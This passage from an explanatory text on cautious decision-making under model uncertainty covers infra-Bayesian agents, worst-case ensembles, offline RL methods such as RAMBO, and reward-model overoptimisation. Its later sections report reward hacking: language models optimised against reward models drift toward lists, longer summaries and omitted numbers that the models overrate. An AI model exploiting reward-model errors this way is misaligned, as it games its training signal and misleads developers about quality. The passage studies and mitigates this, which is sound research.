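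The misinformed Bayesian's prior of 1 per cent was therefore a quarter of what it needed to avoid the trap. A Bayesian that had no idea how common risky worlds were, and so gave risky and safe worlds an even chance, would have avoided the trap as the infra-Bayesian agent did, and given up about as much in safe worlds. So the experiment shows the danger of being confident and wrong about a catastrophe, but not that the agent needed to do without a prior.

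With the same numbers, an agent that takes the higher-reward arm until its first catastrophe gains 40 over 100 pulls in a safe world and loses an average of about 609 in a risky one. Avoiding the arm throughout is better on average if more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. The earlier threshold was lower, at 4 per cent, because an agent that looks only one step ahead ignores that it can stop after the first loss.

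### What the experiment leaves untested

Both agents had the true world among their models. The misinformed Bayesian failed because it gave that world too little weight, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad prior, not the absence of a true model. The infra-Bayesian agent was cautious because its designers put the safe and risky worlds inside one hypothesis. If the designers had made these worlds separate hypotheses with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the agent would have pulled the trapped arm as often as the misinformed Bayesian did.

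A learner with low maxmin regret against both a "safe" and a "risky" hypothesis would have to try the arm with the higher usual reward often enough to find out whether it was a trap. In a risky world, its first catastrophe would take 100 pulls on average, for a total loss of about 960. In a safe world, each pull gains 0.4, so 2,400 pulls would make up for a loss of that size. Exploring this way is sensible over a long run if the losses are recoverable, but not if the first catastrophe ends the run. A designer who wants the agent never to touch the trap has to keep both worlds in one hypothesis and accept that, if the arm is safe, the agent will never learn this.

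The two-armed problem with changing payoffs comes closer to testing the central claim, since past rewards don't reliably predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst result was better than that of Bayesian agents certain of one particular pair of probabilities. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm. A more convincing test would need an environment where a Bayesian agent would choose badly with any reasonable prior, but a partial description would still be true.

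## Approximating the worst case in trained neural networks

The agents in the guardrail and infra-Bayesian experiments had few enough models that a program could find the worst one exactly. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable parameters, and vastly many settings of them fit the same data about equally well. No computer can check them all, so developers replace the exact worst case with an approximation they can calculate.

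### Substitutes for the minimum

The simplest substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network makes its own prediction, and the agent acts on the lowest. A variant takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

average prediction − λ × variance of the predictions.

Another approach trains a single network as an adversary. The network must still fit the recorded data, but where the data are consistent with more than one prediction, training pushes it towards the one that is worst for the agent.

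Suppose five networks score two answers from a chatbot.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 3.68 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average favours A, while the other two rules favour B. The penalised average would also favour A if λ were below about 0.20.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from the exponential formula behind the multiplier rule, with β in place of θ. The formula approaches the average as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). For answer A, β = 1 gives 3.61, close to the penalised average of 3.68. At β = 0.5 the formula gives 2.80, but the penalised average is −0.24, which is lower than any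 network's score. A large λ can therefore make an agent more pessimistic than its models justify. With only five networks, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

A small ensemble can err in the other direction by missing the worst model. If the designer of the cooling agent drew five models at random from the posterior, there would be only a 23 per cent chance of including the failure model M3, which has a weight of 0.05. Without M3, maxmin picks New. The designer would need 45 draws to have a 90 per cent chance of including M3.

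### Why pessimism helps when the data are fixed

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy from recorded data and cannot try out actions. The cooling agent would be in this position if it had ten years of plant logs and had to settle on a policy before touching the controls. An ordinary learner looks for the policy with the highest predicted value. Predictions are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the logs, and if the learner overestimates the value of such an action, it tends to favor policies that take it. The learner never sees the disappointing result that would correct the estimate.

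A short argument shows why pessimism helps. Let V(π) be a policy's true value and L(π) its lowest value over the set of plausible models. If the set contains the true model, L(π) is never above V(π). Let π₁ be the maxmin policy and π₂ any other policy. Then

V(π₂) − V(π₁) ≤ V(π₂) − L(π₁) ≤ V(π₂) − L(π₂).

The second step holds because π₁ is the maxmin policy, so L(π₁) is at least L(π₂). The right-hand side depends only on how uncertain the agent is about π₂. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data describe accurately, however wrong its models are about other policies.

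*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) relies on a theorem by Uehara and Sun that makes this precise. The bound on the shortfall grows with √C, where C measures how poorly the data cover π₂. C is at most the largest ratio between how often π₂ takes an action in some state and how often that combination appears in the data. If a good policy always uses a setting that makes up 1 per cent of the logs, C could be as high as 100, which would make the bound ten times as large as with perfect coverage. If the logs never contain the setting, the theorem may guarantee nothing.

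### Training a policy against an adversarial model

Rigter and colleagues turned this theory into a practical method, RAMBO:

1. Train a model on the data to predict the next state and reward.
2. Starting from recorded states, use the model to simulate a few steps of the current policy.
3. Adjust the policy to raise its predicted return, using both recorded and simulated steps.
4. Adjust the model to lower λ × V(π, m) minus the average log-probability that it gives the recorded transitions, then return to step 2.

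In step 4, the log-probability keeps the model accurate where there are data. It does not directly constrain the model elsewhere, so the first term can make the predictions there steadily worse for the policy.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on 12 datasets, which covered three simulated robots and four qualities of recorded behaviour. On each dataset, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. RAMBO's scores totalled 826.2, compared with 694.4 without the adversary and 773.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. But the 826.2 total uses the best of three settings for each dataset, judged by results in the simulator, and one of those settings had no adversary. When they chose the settings from offline training alone, the total was 785.5. This total is fairer for an agent that cannot experiment, and it still averages about 7.6 points per dataset more than the version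 without an adversary.

RAMBO did worse than most of its rivals on the datasets that included expert behaviour. On six maze tasks it scored 67.0 in total, while the best rival, which used no world model, scored 378.0. Rigter and colleagues suggest that agents trained on learned models may be too aggressive in mazes and run into the walls, a problem that training against an adversary evidently did not fix.

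The amount of pessimism is also hard to control. RAMBO's λ was only 0.0003 when the adversary was on. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested higher values on one of the robot datasets. At 0.005, the agent's value estimates were not clearly different from those with no adversary. At 0.05 they plunged without settling, and at 0.1 training collapsed. Qiao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a setting that goes from no visible effect to collapse is a poor way to choose a level of caution. Their method instead trains the model to predict a state about as bad as the worst one within a chosen distance of each recorded next state. That distance sets the level of pessimism. They report that this significantly outperforms RAMBO.

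*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains a policy against an adversarial model, and tests it in conditions that differ from the data. It reports better results than several earlier methods on 12 robot tasks with added noise and on three tasks that involve controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

### What the pessimist gives up

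*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) argues for averaging over models instead. In its simplest example, an agent will choose between two options 100 times, but its data cover only the first, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses the first option. A Bayesian agent tries the second and then sticks with whichever seems better.

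Suppose the Bayesian needs ten pulls to learn how often the second arm pays. If the arm pays 90 per cent of the time, the Bayesian earns about 90 and the pessimist earns 50. If it pays 10 per cent of the time, the Bayesian earns 46 and the pessimist earns 50. The trial is a good bet because a bad pull loses little, unlike in the infra-Bayesian experiment, where one pull of the trapped arm could lose 1,000.

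Ni and colleagues' Bayesian agent performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, which is when copying it helps least. Its training still accounted for uncertainty by stopping each simulated sequence when the models disagreed too much, which kept the agent from learning from the least reliable predictions. Ni and colleagues show that an agent can handle model error without assuming the worst about every unfamiliar action, provided it can adapt safely once it starts acting.

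### How optimisation exploits a reward model

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score.

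Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose 0.1 per cent of answers are bad but score higher than all the others. Best-of-16 returns one of these bad answers 1.6 per cent of the time, and best-of-512 does so 40 per cent of the time. The reward model is the same in both cases, but the wider search finds its errors more often. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*.

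Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove an upper bound on the shortfall of best-of-n. One part of the bound falls in proportion to 1/n, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a good one. The other part grows in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. They also construct problems in which the shortfall grows at about that rate. Generating more answers therefore helps only up to some number, which a developer may not know.

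### Worst-case scores from several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. They used these labels to train five smaller reward models, typically with 44 million parameters each. In some runs they first reversed a random quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then optimised a language model against one small model at a time, or against the average, the minimum or the penalised average of all five, and used the large model to score the results.

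With best-of-n and n up to 12,500, all three ensemble rules improved the final score over a single model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from using five models instead of one. Pessimism still mattered with noisy labels, because optimising the average eventually made answers worse, while optimising the minimum or the penalised average did not.

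Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic methods, the minimum and the penalised average, reduced it but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

This test was favourable in one respect, because randomly reversed labels do not consistently favour one kind of answer. Human judgements can consistently favour longer answers, for example, and every model in the ensemble can then learn the same bias.

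### When every network makes the same mistake

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about answers that optimisation had selected, especially when the models came from different pretrained networks. Enlarging the models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters did not remove this disagreement.

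On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model preferred the best-of-n summary to one from the original language model. The rate was 85.3 per cent with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with the average of five pretrained separately. Using the minimum of the five scores instead of the average did slightly better for smaller models on this task, but the researchers found it worse overall.

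Some errors persisted in every ensemble. Using the ensembles to train a chatbot to be helpful raised the share of its answers in list format to about 50 per cent, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models consistently scored these changes as improvements.

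The minimum fails when all the networks share an error. Suppose we add an answer C to the earlier table. Its true quality is 3, but the five networks score it 8.0, 8.2, 7.9, 8.1 and 7.8 because they all overrate its format. The lowest score is 7.8 and the penalised average is 7.99, so both cautious rules prefer C to B, whose score of 6 is accurate. The true model lies outside the set, and the argument for pessimism in offline learning no longer applies, because it depends on the lowest prediction never being too high.

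Adding more networks of the same kind helps very little. Suppose each network's error is a shared error plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The lowest independent error averages −1.16σ among five networks, −2.51σ among 100 and −3.24σ among 1,000. If the shared error is 4σ, even the lowest of 1,000 predictions is too high on average.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be high near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too low far from the training data, where the networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. An evaluator can share this error. When they replaced their usual judge with a language model that had not learned from the same preference data, they found more reward hacking. A reviewer should therefore ask where the judge's training data came from before trusting a claim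 that an ensemble has solved the problem.

### Pessimism when a model selects among its own answers

Newer methods for best-of-n do not depend on disagreement between networks. Huang and colleagues limit how far selection can depart from the language model's ordinary behaviour. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is ε, the true average reward of a policy π is at least

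average score under π − ε × √C.

Here C is how many times more often π gives an answer than the original model does, averaged over the answers π gives. A policy that picks evenly from a group making up 1 per cent of the original model's answers has a C of 100. With an ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the overestimate could then be 0.5.

Their algorithm balances a high average score against a penalty that grows with C and has strength β. It sets a threshold score and picks one of the answers above it, each with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, one bad answer scores 1, a hundred good ones score 0.8 and the rest score 0.3. With β = 0.05, the threshold is 0.307 and the algorithm returns the bad answer 1.4 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 would always return it.

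Huang and colleagues tried this method with the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared the method with best-of-8,192 for four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the language model's ordinary answers.

| Size of reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
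| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism improved results with the weakest reward model but not with the two largest. These results use the best β for each case, and many of the differences across the three tasks were not statistically significant.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. If the small network's error on a new answer is large, the answer is probably unlike those it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. Making the small network more accurate did not help, perhaps because it then reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers too.

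They used a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the penalty only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on two harder sets of problems, with n = 512.

| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Much of the gain on GSM8K came from not searching too widely. The reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent at its best n, so a developer who knew when to stop would have lost less than two points by using it alone. On the harder problems, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most ordinary answer. That policy is useful when the reward model is very poor, but it would also make an agent pass over its best answer when that answer was unusual.

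### From narrow tasks to the open world

In these experiments the researchers could look up the right answer, measure a simulated robot's progress or ask a larger model to judge. They often used the results to choose λ, β or the length of a simulation. A designer who deploys an agent in the open world may have no reliable score to tune against until something has gone wrong. The fall in RAMBO's total from 826.2 to 785.5 gives some idea of how much performance is lost by choosing without such a score, even with only three settings to choose from.

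The experiments also measure average performance on tasks where mistakes do little harm. A wrong answer on GSM8K lowers the score by one question, and a robot that falls over in a simulator starts again. An improvement from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent is no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million actions and cannot be undone. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested only reasoning. Huang and colleagues leave more realistic environments to future work.

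Shared errors are likely to matter more outside the laboratory. Suppose the cooling agent's logs contain no run above the plant's rated pressure. Five networks trained on those logs may all predict that output will keep rising with pressure, but their agreement would be no evidence that the plant can withstand it. A measure of unfamiliarity might flag raising the pressure above the rating, and the agent could then ask an engineer.

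The unfamiliarity measure would have to separate important novelty from trivial novelty, because almost every situation in a complex environment is new in some respect. An agent that asked about every new situation would be useless, but if it learned to ignore small differences, it might miss one that mattered. Before deployment, the designer can test whether the agent detects important novelty by withholding every record of one known type of failure from training, simulating that failure, and checking whether the agent's lowest prediction falls or its unfamiliarity measure rises.
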